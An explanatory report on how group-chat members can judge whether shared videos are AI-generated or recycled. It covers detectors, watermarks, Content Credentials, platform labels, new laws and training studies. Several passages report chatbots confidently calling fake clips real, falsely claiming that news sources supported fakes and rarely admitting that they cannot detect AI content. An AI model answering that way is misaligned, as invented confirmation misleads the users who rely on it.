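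NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* has a free demo that accepts MP4, M4V and WebM files of up to 100 megabytes. EBU notes that the demo can be slow and that the product is for newsrooms and moderators. Google, Meta and TikTok also have free checkers, with video size limits of 50 to 100 megabytes, but these look for marks that the companies' own AI tools leave in a file.

The size limits rarely matter for a clip from a chat, since one minute of video at five megabits a second is under 40 megabytes. The limits are more likely to rule out a long, high-quality original, which is the copy most worth testing. If a group member can find the post that a clip came from, a copy downloaded there will usually give a detector more data to analyze than the version in the chat.

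### Asking a chatbot whether a clip is AI-generated

Many people will ask a chatbot they already use whether a video is real. Chomnalez and Marchl tested how well this works for *AI Fools Itself* (NewsGuard, January 2026). They made 20 videos of false news stories with OpenAI's generator Sora and used a free website to remove Sora's visible logo. They then asked three chatbots whether each video was real and, separately, whether it was AI-generated, for 40 answers per chatbot.

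Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers (95%), ChatGPT in 37 (92.5%) and Gemini in 31 (78%), counting refusals to answer as failures. All three said a video of a Delta Air Lines employee kicking a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat was real. ChatGPT and Gemini also claimed that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. A false claim of news support is worse than a wrong guess because it sounds like independent confirmation.

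When the videos still had the logo, the failure rates dropped to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. The chatbots were mostly recognizing the logo, which any viewer could do. Even then, Grok once mistook it for the logo of a nonexistent broadcaster called "Sora News".

The chatbots rarely disclosed that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT doesn't have this ability. Google replied that it had only announced checks for content made with its own AI.

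The test included no real videos, so it can't show how often the chatbots would call real footage fake. It also used videos from only one generator and tested chatbot versions that have since been replaced. NewsGuard did not name the versions, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

#### Later models

Liang and colleagues tested two later models on both real and AI-generated clips. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified only 2.9% to 4.4% of the AI-generated clips as AI, depending on how the researchers phrased the request, and judged more than 99% of the real ones to be real. When they asked for a numerical rating instead, it rated AI-generated clips higher than their real counterparts 62% of the time. GPT-5.5 therefore detected some difference between the two, but a user who asked for a plain verdict would have been told "real"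 almost every time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught at least half of the AI-generated clips with every phrasing of the question, much better than the Gemini version in NewsGuard's test, but was wrong about roughly a quarter of the real clips.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change a smaller model's verdict. A 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labeled 85.2% of the AI-generated clips as AI when it had to choose between two answers, but only 5.5% when it first had to rate several aspects of the clip, so its verdicts were weak evidence of whether a clip was AI-generated.

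#### Full Fact's trial

A chatbot with web access can also look for reports about a clip. Full Fact tested this on claims it was about to check. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare with NewsGuard's.

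The errors involved both AI-generated and recycled videos. Grok accepted as real AI-generated clips of a small boat crossing the English Channel and of a cost-of-living protest. Grok and one Gemini model also repeated the claim that the Spanish football fans from A Coruña were protesting in Albania. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station that people were sharing as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv, ChatGPT wrongly identified it as a residential fire in Tel Aviv in October 2024 and gave a street and broadcaster that were also wrong. Someone who knew how reverse image search works might have found this answer especially convincing.

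Some chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact published its article. That helps people who ask a few days later, but clips spread fastest before anyone has checked them.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary app and had sent links to posts rather than the videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. The objection about links is fair, because a model that can't open the video can use only the caption. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, by which time the fact-checks could have supplied the answers.

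### When "not AI" is the right answer

As with the corridor video, a correct "not AI" verdict can make recycled footage look confirmed. After the same floods in Nepal, people shared a video of an elephant rescuing a man. Lead Stories found that it was real footage, filmed in India weeks earlier.

In the imagined war-news group, 200 of the year's 1,000 videos are false, and 40 of those are AI-generated. A perfect detector would flag those 40 and label the other 960 "not AI", but 160 of the 960 are still false. A "not AI" verdict therefore lowers the chance that a video is false from 20% to about 17%.

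Calling a real video AI-generated can also help a false caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro told Full Fact that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact-check came out. Someone who trusted that answer would have been right to reject the caption, but anyone who found the original recording could disprove their reason. Once people in a chat learn that the fire was real, they may find the caption more believable than before.

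## Watermarks, Content Credentials and platform labels

A detector can only estimate a clip's origin from how it looks, but a company that runs a video generator knows which clips it produced and can mark each one with a visible logo, a hidden signal in the pixels or signed data attached to the file. Social media platforms can read some of these marks and label the post. If a checker finds a mark, AI almost certainly made or altered the clip. A missing mark proves little, because many generators don't add marks and many copies have lost them.

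### The Susan Dell clip

On 16 October 2026, an Instagram account for AI-made "hyperrealism" posted a video of Susan Dell, a philanthropist and the wife of Dell Technologies' chief executive, dancing in a red dress on a patio. The post had an AI disclaimer, and its Spanish caption named the video editor CapCut and the generator Seedance 2.5 as the tools used. A week later, another Instagram account reposted the clip with a Portuguese caption that said the video was AI-made fiction about a conspiracy theory that Dell is descended from reptiles.

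On 28 October, an X account posted the clip with the words "OMG, this isn't AI." Both disclaimers were gone, but two account names were still on the picture, one legible and one blurred. Lead Stories followed the legible name to the second Instagram account, where the other name was clearer, and followed that name to the original post.

The detectors were less conclusive than the stamped names, which gave a definite answer and could be followed without special software. Hive rated the clip 87.5% likely to be AI-generated, while Sightengine's reading started at 4% and rose to 99% as the clip played.

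### Visible marks

A visible mark can be a generator's logo or the account name of the person who made the clip. Anyone can read it, and because it is part of the picture, it usually survives re-encoding and screen recording. It may be illegible in a poor copy, and cropping can remove it. Some generators never add a logo, and others leave it out for paying customers.

Some users of OpenAI's Sora app expect its AI-generated videos to fool people. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 videos in the app. One user predicted what would happen outside it: "Someone removes the watermark and people will think it's real." Another expected their own mother to fall for a video. The comments don't show how often this happens, but NewsGuard's testers easily found a free website that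 removed the watermark.

A logo can also mislead in the other direction, since anyone can paste one onto genuine footage.

### A signal hidden in the pixels

Google's SynthID changes a picture by amounts too small to see, and a matching detector looks for the changes. It uses trained neural networks, but a simpler textbook method shows how an invisible mark can be readable. The generator keeps a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel at random. It makes each "+1" pixel slightly brighter and each "−1" pixel slightly darker. To check a picture, the detector multiplies each pixel's brightness (measured from the picture's average) by its number in the pattern and averages the results:

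score = (1/n) × Σ (pattern × brightness)

In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses cancel and the score is close to zero, but in a marked picture the tiny changes all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a frame has 921,600 pixels (1,280 × 720) whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Chance would move the score by about 50/√921,600, or 0.052. If the generator changed each pixel by one step, the score would be about 1, or 19 times the chance variation.

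Copying weakens the signal. Halving the width and height merges each block of four pixels into one, and the pluses and minuses within a block partly cancel. In this example, the score falls from 19 to about five times the chance variation. Compression weakens the signal further because it discards faint detail to save space. Practical watermarks are designed to withstand such changes better than this simple one, but they have limits too.

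The EBU warns that SynthID can struggle with heavily compressed, filtered or edited material, and saw it miss a Google AI image that had been photographed on a screen. A screenshot is an easier test because it copies the picture without a camera. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes watermarks as better than metadata at surviving screenshots. A screen recording of a video probably falls between the two, since the phone compresses the picture again but does not photograph it from an angle.

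Google has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners. A partner may not mark everything it makes. For example, OpenAI lists SynthID, Google's watermark, for images and audio but not for video.

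Meta has its own watermark, called Content Seal, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has its own invisible marks. The bigger gap is that some generators add no marks at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026) points out that many AI tools have little incentive to adopt such standards. Someone who wants to deceive people can use one of these tools.

### Signed data in the file

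Content Credentials are a signed record attached to a file, under an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A generator, editing program or camera records what it did, for example that an AI model created the picture. It then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key. A viewer program recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the signer's public certificate. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the hashes no longer match.

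Content Credentials give more information than a watermark, including who signed the file and often which tool they used. Anyone can read them with a free viewer. But the signature proves only who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, so the reader still has to trust what the signer says about it.

Content Credentials are easily lost because they are stored in the file's metadata, not in the picture itself. OpenAI says that uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can remove them. Screen recordings don't preserve them either.

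Joining the coalition doesn't guarantee that a company marks its files. Meta is on the C2PA steering committee, but Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found in March 2026 that images and videos from Meta's meta.ai site didn't seem to have Content Credentials. Meta used an older kind of tag for the images.

| Mark | Who can read it | After re-encoding | After screen recording |
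|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo or account name | Any viewer | Usually survives, sometimes blurred | Usually survives |
| SynthID | Google's checkers and some partners' | Often survives, but heavy compression can defeat it | Uncertain |
| Content Credentials | Anyone with a viewer | Usually lost | Lost |

### What reaches WhatsApp or Telegram

When someone saves a clip from a post and sends it to a chat, the platform's label is lost, but any logo or account name in the picture should remain. Content Credentials usually don't survive, because WhatsApp and Telegram normally compress videos. Both apps also let people send a video uncompressed, as a file or document. This can preserve any credentials still in the sender's copy, but a clip saved from social media has usually lost them already.

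SynthID may still be readable when a video arrives, but the evidence is indirect because the known failures involve heavy compression in general, not measurements of these two apps.

### What a group member can check now

The easiest way to check a video is to upload it to Google's Gemini app and ask whether AI made it. Google says people have used this check 50 million times. It also works through Google Search features such as Lens and Circle to Search, and Google has been adding it to Chrome. The Gemini app can also read Content Credentials, so users no longer need a separate viewer, but they do need a Google account. In May 2026, heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reported that Google was closing an earlier checking page that didn't require registration.

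Gemini may also base its answer on how the clip looks, which is much weaker evidence. An answer that reports a SynthID watermark is based on a detected mark, while one that mentions only strange lighting or smooth skin is a guess, like the chatbots' answers in the tests described earlier.

| Checker | Marks it looks for | Accepts video |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | SynthID from Google's tools, Content Credentials | Yes |
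| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials from OpenAI's tools | No, only images and audio |
| Meta | Content Seal from Meta's tools | Yes |
| TikTok | Invisible watermarks and Content Credentials from TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Yes |

The maker of the Susan Dell clip used CapCut, so TikTok's checker would be the natural one to try. But a person who has only the copy from X doesn't know that and would have to try each checker. Journalists who suspect that a video came from OpenAI have tried uploading screenshots to the company's checker, which might give a clue about the whole clip.

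OpenAI's documentation lists several possible explanations for a negative result: someone has stripped the metadata, the watermark has degraded, the model predates the marks, or another company's model made the file. Checkers can also miss files made by their own company's models. According to the EBU, a Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's tool failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

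In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public checkers from 13 companies that generate images, video or audio. Seven didn't seem to have one. In 243 tests, only one of the checkers recognised every image from its own company's generator. The companies may have added or improved checkers since, because new laws had taken effect only ten days earlier.

### Whether platforms label AI posts

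A platform can label a post as AI-made if the uploader declares it, the file has a mark or the platform's own software flags it. Indicator tested this labelling in autumn 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool.

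The March 2026 audit used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn.

IPTC (2026), the standards body behind the older tag that Meta uses, attributes the platforms' failures largely to incompatible formats. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read Meta's tags and OpenAI's credentials but not Google's more complex ones. Each therefore recognised content from two of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. Instagram seemed to check for the older tag and ignore Content Credentials.

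These audits tested an easy case, since the files came straight from large companies that mark at least some of their output. A clip that has passed through several accounts, or came from a generator that adds no marks, would be harder to label. The audits also included many still images, so the rates for video alone may differ.

Suppose 10% of the realistic posts a person sees are AI-generated, and platforms never label real ones by mistake. On a platform that labels half of the AI posts, 5.3% of the unlabelled posts would still be AI-generated. At Instagram's March labelling rate, the share would be 8.7%, so a viewer there would have learned almost nothing from the absence of a label.

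#### New rules on Instagram and YouTube

Instagram already required people to label AI-generated content. On 2 December 2026, it announced that it would also stop recommending the posts of users who fail to label realistic AI-made people and scenes (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Instagram admits that its systems will sometimes be wrong, and creators can ask for a review. The penalty works only if Instagram can recognise unlabelled AI videos, which it did badly in March.

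YouTube also labels AI videos that creators haven't declared, but it doesn't recommend those videos less often or stop them from earning money, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. YouTube creators therefore have less to lose than Instagram creators by not declaring a video.

Neither policy would have stopped the false claim about Susan Dell. The maker had followed Instagram's rules, and the false claim appeared on X.

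### What labels do to belief

Research on AI labels is mixed. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, summarises studies in which AI labels made people more sceptical of articles and less willing to share them. In other studies, labels did little to make an article less persuasive. Extra information attached to deepfake videos made people less likely to accept their claims, but the John Carter experiments showed that many still rely on a video after a warning.

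Shen and colleagues cite two studies that may help explain the disagreement. Chen and co-workers found that people's judgments of AI images depend on the label's design and how much seems to be at stake. Li and Yang found that labels helped people recognise AI-generated content but hardly changed how they perceived it. A label can therefore tell people how a video was made without changing what they think of its message.

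That would make sense, because a video made with AI isn't necessarily false. An AI-made animation of how an earthquake happened can be accurate, but a label that lowers trust in every AI-made video will lower trust in that animation too. A viewer who knows that AI videos can be accurate may also read the label and still believe a video of a collapse that never happened.

Labels on some fakes might also make unlabelled fakes look genuine. Psychologists have found that when fact-checkers' warnings appear on some false headlines, people rate the false headlines without one as slightly more accurate than they otherwise would. This "implied truth effect" is small and comes from studies of written headlines, so its size for AI labels on video is uncertain. The Repost mentions a similar concern, a possible "boomerang effect" of AI labelling. Platforms missed between a third and six-sevenths of AI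 posts in the March audit, so viewers would have plenty of unlabelled fakes to misjudge.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two relevant duties, both in force since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a form that software can read and detect, and people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. An amendment adopted this summer gave generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, which now covers both old and new generators.

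Clips already circulating before August don't need marks, though the Commission recommends adding them where possible, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

Article 50 applies to companies that provide AI systems and to those who use them, known as deployers. The Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose as a deployer. The person who posted the Dell clip on X as "not AI" was sharing a video, so Article 50 wouldn't have required them to disclose anything. Some reports describe the duties too broadly. The EBU writes that all AI-generated content in the EU needs a label, and The Next Web writes that platforms have to label it.

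The Commission gives companies some choice about how to mark their output. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission's lawyers and experts haven't found any single technique that meets the Act's standard, so companies need to combine several, such as metadata and watermarks. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to do this. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part of the code that includes a promise to build a public checker.

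California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires AI providers that serve California and have at least a million users to offer a public tool for checking whether content is AI-generated.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, give platforms a larger role. Generator companies must add both a visible label and a mark in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the mark and label posts that carry it, and they may label a post as suspected AI if they find other signs. India amended its internet rules in February 2026. Large platforms there must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label any that is synthetic.

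The Chinese and Indian approaches could catch a fake even if its maker did not disclose it, but they rely on the same marks and detectors as the other approaches. The audits above do not show the effect of these laws, because China's covers different platforms and the others are too recent.

### Recycled footage and signed cameras

These AI marks don't help with recycled footage, because a camera recorded it. The EU's disclosure duty doesn't apply either because, according to Mondaq, the Act's definition of a deepfake covers only AI-generated or manipulated content. Someone can put a false date on a genuine video without breaking any labelling rule described here.

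Content Credentials could help in another way, because cameras can sign files too. The standard can record how and when someone made a file. Google's Pixel 10 phone adds Content Credentials to photographs, and Google has announced the same for video on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones. If a phone had signed the video of red lights that people shared as drones over RAF Lakenheath in November, a capture date in May would have disproved the caption, even if a reverse image search found no older copy.

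For Content Credentials to reveal a video's age in a group chat, the phone that filmed it would have to sign the file, every app along the way would have to preserve the record, and the recipient's app would have to show the date. Most old footage, such as that of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin, was never signed, and signing it today would not prove when it was filmed. If cameras that sign their files become common, people might start to expect a signed date on new footage, but genuine witnesses with older phones would then look suspicious.

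A signed date can also be accurate but misleading. If someone films a screen playing an old video, the camera will correctly sign the new footage with the current date.

Labels for genuine footage may make recycled clips more convincing. Google says Meta will start labelling photos and videos on Instagram that have a camera's Content Credentials. If the label shows only that a camera recorded the video, a real clip of last year's flood will have it, and people may take the label as support for a caption that says the flood is happening now. Showing the capture date next to the label would give them a reason to doubt the caption.

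## Training, corrections and the risk of doubting real footage

Members of a group chat could get better at judging clips if they learned to check clips themselves, or if someone corrected false ones after they arrived. Both approaches can also make people distrust genuine footage, because the easiest way to miss fewer fakes is to call more clips fake.

### Discernment and suspicion

Discernment is the ability to tell true material from false. Researchers often measure it as people's average belief in true items minus their average belief in false ones. Suppose a class rates true posts at 5 out of 7 and false posts at 3, then rates them at 4 and 2 after a lesson. Belief in the false posts has dropped by a point, which looks like success if nobody reports the ratings for true posts. But the gap is still 2, so the class has become more suspicious without getting better at telling true posts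 from false ones. For verdicts of "real" or "AI", d′ also measures discernment, because it doesn't change when a person merely lowers the threshold for saying "AI".

Some people are already too suspicious. In a Canadian study by the media-literacy organisation MediaSmarts (2025), most participants tended to call things false whether or not they were. A lesson that only teaches doubt would make such people more likely to reject things that are true.

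### Lessons in spotting visual flaws

Most trials of this kind use still images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* tested five short lessons on Americans, with 1,112 people in the final analysis. Each person then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated. People without a lesson recognised 61.3% of the AI images. A written list of common flaws, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, raised that by 7.5 percentage points, and the same list with a picture of each flaw raised it by 13. The other three lessons (a spot-the-flaw game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how generators work) made no clear difference.

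With the pictured list, the share of real images that people recognised as real also fell, from 84% to 80%, though this could be chance. The researchers concluded that none of their lessons increased scepticism, but their statistical test was inconclusive, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to nine percentage points.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute expert talk with 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones. Half the analysts judged one set of images before the talk and a second set after it, and the other half judged the sets in the opposite order. The paper reports a gain of 9 points overall and 14.2 points on real images, which would make the training unusually successful.

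Those figures are probably too high. They come from a regression term that compares how much the two halves improved, but both halves heard the talk, so the term mostly reflects which set of images was harder. A fairer comparison from the same regression is between untrained and trained analysts judging the same images. Accuracy was 72% without the talk and 78% with it on one set, and 68% and 73% on the other. The talk therefore seems to have added five or six points, about eight on AI images and three on real ones. This fits the paper's signal detection analysis, in which d′ rose by 0.36 and the analysts moved slightly towards answering "AI". A large gain on real images would have moved them towards answering "real".

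The table applies the earlier base-rate calculation to both trials. The analysts' rates are averages over the two image sets.

| Group | AI images called AI | Real images called AI | d′ | "AI" verdicts that are right if 10% of images are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no lesson | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 30% |
| Public, written list | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 31% |
| Public, pictured list | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 29% |
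| Analysts, before the talk | about 78% | about 36% | 1.1 | 19% |
| Analysts, after the talk | about 86% | about 33% | 1.5 | 22% |

Among 1,000 images, 100 of them AI-generated, the pictured list would help people catch 13 more fakes but lead them to reject about 36 more genuine pictures, so they would make more mistakes overall. The list did improve people's ability to tell fake images from genuine ones (d′), but in a chat where fakes are uncommon, the extra suspicion would cause more mistakes than the extra skill would prevent.

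The gains also fade. Two weeks later, people who had seen the pictured list scored about five points higher than the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance. Training may also raise confidence more than skill, or for longer. The group that practised with feedback scored no better than the untrained group but rated its confidence six points higher, although that gap could also be due to chance. Overconfidence would matter in a chat, since Xue and colleagues found that overconfident people were more willing to share clips.

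#### Being told the answer

Video trials are rarer. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 talking-head videos from each of two older deepfake collections. After each answer, the website told participants whether the video was real or fake. They then judged the same videos again in a new order.

Participants had already seen every answer, so anyone who remembered them would have scored 100%. Average accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. People missed fewer fakes and called real videos fake about as often as before, so the gain counts as better discernment. Participants changed their verdict on 28% of the videos in one collection and 33% in the other, and some of those changes were from right to wrong. If people forget this easily, someone who reads that a clip is fake may well accept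 it again two months later.

None of these trials trained people on clips from a current video generator. The lessons covered flaws made by image generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and today's video tools may not make the same ones.

### Lessons in checking sources

Lessons in source checking should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on how good the generators are, and they are the only kind that could help with recycled footage. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two such lessons on 2,666 adults representative of the German population. One taught lateral reading, which means finding out what others say about a news outlet instead of studying its own page. The other taught people to search for the claim itself.

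Both lessons improved discernment slightly, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later all the groups had improved, including the one with no lesson, and the differences between them were no longer clear. The lessons didn't backfire. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources on average, and searching raised trust in trustworthy ones.

The reverse image search trial by Qian and colleagues was the most relevant to recycled footage, but its immediate gains were small, even among people who earned a dollar per search. Longer teaching may do more. In a school trial with 366 seventh and eighth graders, those whose teachers gave them four 90-minute lessons on checking and comparing sources were still better at it than other pupils at a later follow-up. However, few adults will take six hours of lessons to check videos shared in a family chat.

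#### Lessons that leave trust in true posts alone

Ofcom's *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026) reports on a trial that the British communications regulator ran in March 2025. Its 6,000 participants judged 15 social media posts, ten true and five false. Some first took a short quiz, with feedback on whether each answer was right and tips on spotting false content. Others saw labels on the false posts, and some got both. The best combination was the quiz, a reminder halfway through and a fact-checker's label, which raised the accuracy score on false posts by about 19% compared with no help. No version significantly changed the score on true posts.

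The quiz alone did better than labels alone, even though the labels told people which posts were false. This result is encouraging, but people took the test right after the quiz, and the posts were claims about subjects such as migration and health, not videos of events.

Another approach is to teach the tactics that false posts use, such as fear and borrowed authority. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave 749 Americans one of several briefings and asked them to rate 20 written claims. Belief in true claims was the same in every group, at about 5.1 out of 7. The full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. For claims on unfamiliar subjects, it widened the gap by 0.42 points, a clearer gain.

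The full briefing included a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false. When the researchers briefed an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the tactics without that reminder, it trusted true claims less but didn't trust false claims any less. Genuine earthquake videos are frightening too, so a lesson that teaches viewers to treat fear as a warning sign also needs to remind them that a frightening video may be real.

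Ofcom's quiz improved people's ability to tell real from fake, the briefing on tactics did not harm that ability and may have improved it, and the benefit of the illustrated list of flaws is doubtful.

### Corrections inside a chat

On WhatsApp, the correction has to come from a member. In an experiment in India, researchers used four rumours to test how much the wording of a correction matters. According to BOOM, Sumitra Badrinathan, one of the researchers, said in 2020 that an unsourced correction from a "random guy" had about the same effect as a fact-check from a credible source. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect people to keep writing detailed rebuttals to their peers and suggested a button for expressing doubt.

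This is good news for a member who has doubts but no time to check. But if a correction works without evidence, a wrong one may work too. Someone who writes "that's AI" under genuine footage of a flood could convince the group that it's fake. The experiment didn't test this risk, which deserves at least as much attention as the button.

The format of a correction may matter. Work published by the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, found that voice messages corrected false beliefs better than text or video in India and Pakistan, though it isn't clear whether this holds elsewhere. The same work found that relying on volunteers is a problem because, in private chats, they mostly see information they already agree with. People who would object to a false clip are often not in the group where it circulates.

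#### Tiplines

A tipline is a WhatsApp number, run by fact-checkers, to which anyone can forward a suspicious message. India's first official tipline opened in early 2019 for the general election, according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025), and several Indian organisations have run permanent ones since later that year. In early 2022 WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts.

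People can send text, pictures, video, audio or links to a tipline. Meedan's *Insights from 5,700 fact-checks on the WhatsApp Business API* describes the software behind many tiplines. A bot receives the message and offers a menu. A program compares the message with earlier ones to find variations of the same claim. If fact-checkers have already checked the claim, the user gets their report at once. If not, the message joins a queue, and staff decide what to check first.

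How quickly a tipline can answer therefore depends on whether its fact-checkers already know the clip. They often do when the footage is recycled. People shared the football crowd in Kraków as a protest in June and as a World Cup party in July, for example. A tipline that had the June clip on file could answer a July question about it immediately, provided the software recognised the re-encoded copy. A user who sends in a newly generated clip will have to wait and may never get an answer. The reply goes only to the person who asked, so it helps others in the chat only if that person posts it there.

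### Community Notes

On X, Instagram and Facebook, users write notes to correct misleading posts, but most such posts on X and Instagram don't get one. An analysis by Indicator, summarised in EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), found notes on 20.5% of flagged posts on X and 3% of those on Instagram. Meta is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, although its Oversight Board has warned that they can't replace professional fact-checkers.

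Human volunteers seem to neglect video. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) examined English-language posts on X that received notes over three months. Videos made up 26.4% of the posts that only people had annotated and 49.1% of those that only the researchers' AI writer had annotated. AI now writes a large share of notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) found that among posts with a note that raters had judged helpful, 42% had no note from a human writer and 30% had none from an AI. The growth in AI notes should improve coverage of video, but AI writers may misidentify where a clip comes from, as chatbots often have.

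Notes also come late. Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* describes a fake war video that had passed 12 million views before a crowd-sourced note exposed it. In Ofcom's trial, notes alone did not significantly improve people's judgment, perhaps partly because Ofcom's version said only that a post "might be fake", while the other labels said outright that it was.

### When real footage gets called fake

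The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains when people can dismiss real evidence as fake. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the term dates from 2018, when researchers predicted that better deepfakes would help people deny genuine recordings as well as pass off false ones as real.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of denial that often go by the same name. In the first, a person with something to hide claims that a recording is AI-generated. Mohamed's example is the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol, who in July 2023 blamed AI for a leaked conversation that investigators found to be authentic. In the second, members of the public reject a genuine recording because it doesn't suit them, without a liar prompting them.

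Hardly anyone believed him. Of 105 well-liked comments under his statement, 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters thought the recording too full of inside jokes and local slang for the AI of that time, an argument that is weaker now. Mohamed also looked at an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief, posted in March 2024. Here 82.1% of the comments were distrustful, and rightly so, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. Most were about the person who posted it or about politics. People who reject a fake for such reasons will reject a true recording for the same ones. (Commenters are not a fair sample of the public, and both recordings were audio.)

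#### The MIT experiment

Seeing AI videos may be enough to make people doubt the next real one. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 100 people at the MIT Media Lab. One group watched videos that the researchers clearly identified as AI-generated, while a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people.

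The first group reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgment, and less social connection. All of the later videos were genuine, so the extra doubt was misplaced. It arose even though the AI videos had been disclosed, so labels don't prevent this effect even where platforms apply them properly. The experiment was small and measured what people reported feeling, so it doesn't show that they would have made more mistakes. A little more doubt is also reasonable in a feed that mixes real and AI-generated videos.

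#### Cases from the 2026 war

During the rumours that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead, people pointed to a genuine video in which he seemed to have six fingers. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) quotes a post on X, with nearly five million views, arguing that humans don't usually have six fingers but AI does. The extra finger was a trick of the light. People had correctly remembered the advice to count fingers, but they applied it to real footage. When Netanyahu responded with the café video, people called that AI as well, and some had a detector's score that supported this claim.

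During the war, an attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 168 people, many of them children. Social media users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake image of the destruction. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the image was real and that users who linked it to a 2021 attack in Kabul were wrong. Grok told people who asked that the picture was old, and repeated this for hours.

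People can also wrongly dismiss a new picture as recycled. A claim such as "That's from Kabul" sounds as if someone has looked the picture up, and few readers will ask for a link to the original. Fake evidence of this sort is now common. The Oman Observer's longer version of Chopra's report describes invented heatmaps and other imitations of forensic analysis that people use to cast doubt on real images of the war.

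How often this happens is unknown. Brookings, another think tank, counted more than 5,000 Community Notes mentioning AI-generated content early in the war, but pointed out that a note mentioning AI doesn't prove that anyone used it. Some of those notes probably attacked real footage. Experiments suggest that honest mistakes could also be common. In the crisis-footage test by Liang and colleagues, participants judged real clips to be AI-generated 22.8% of the time.

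### What a group member can do

Nobody has tested the following steps together as a routine, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. None of the steps requires the member to decide by eye whether AI made a clip.

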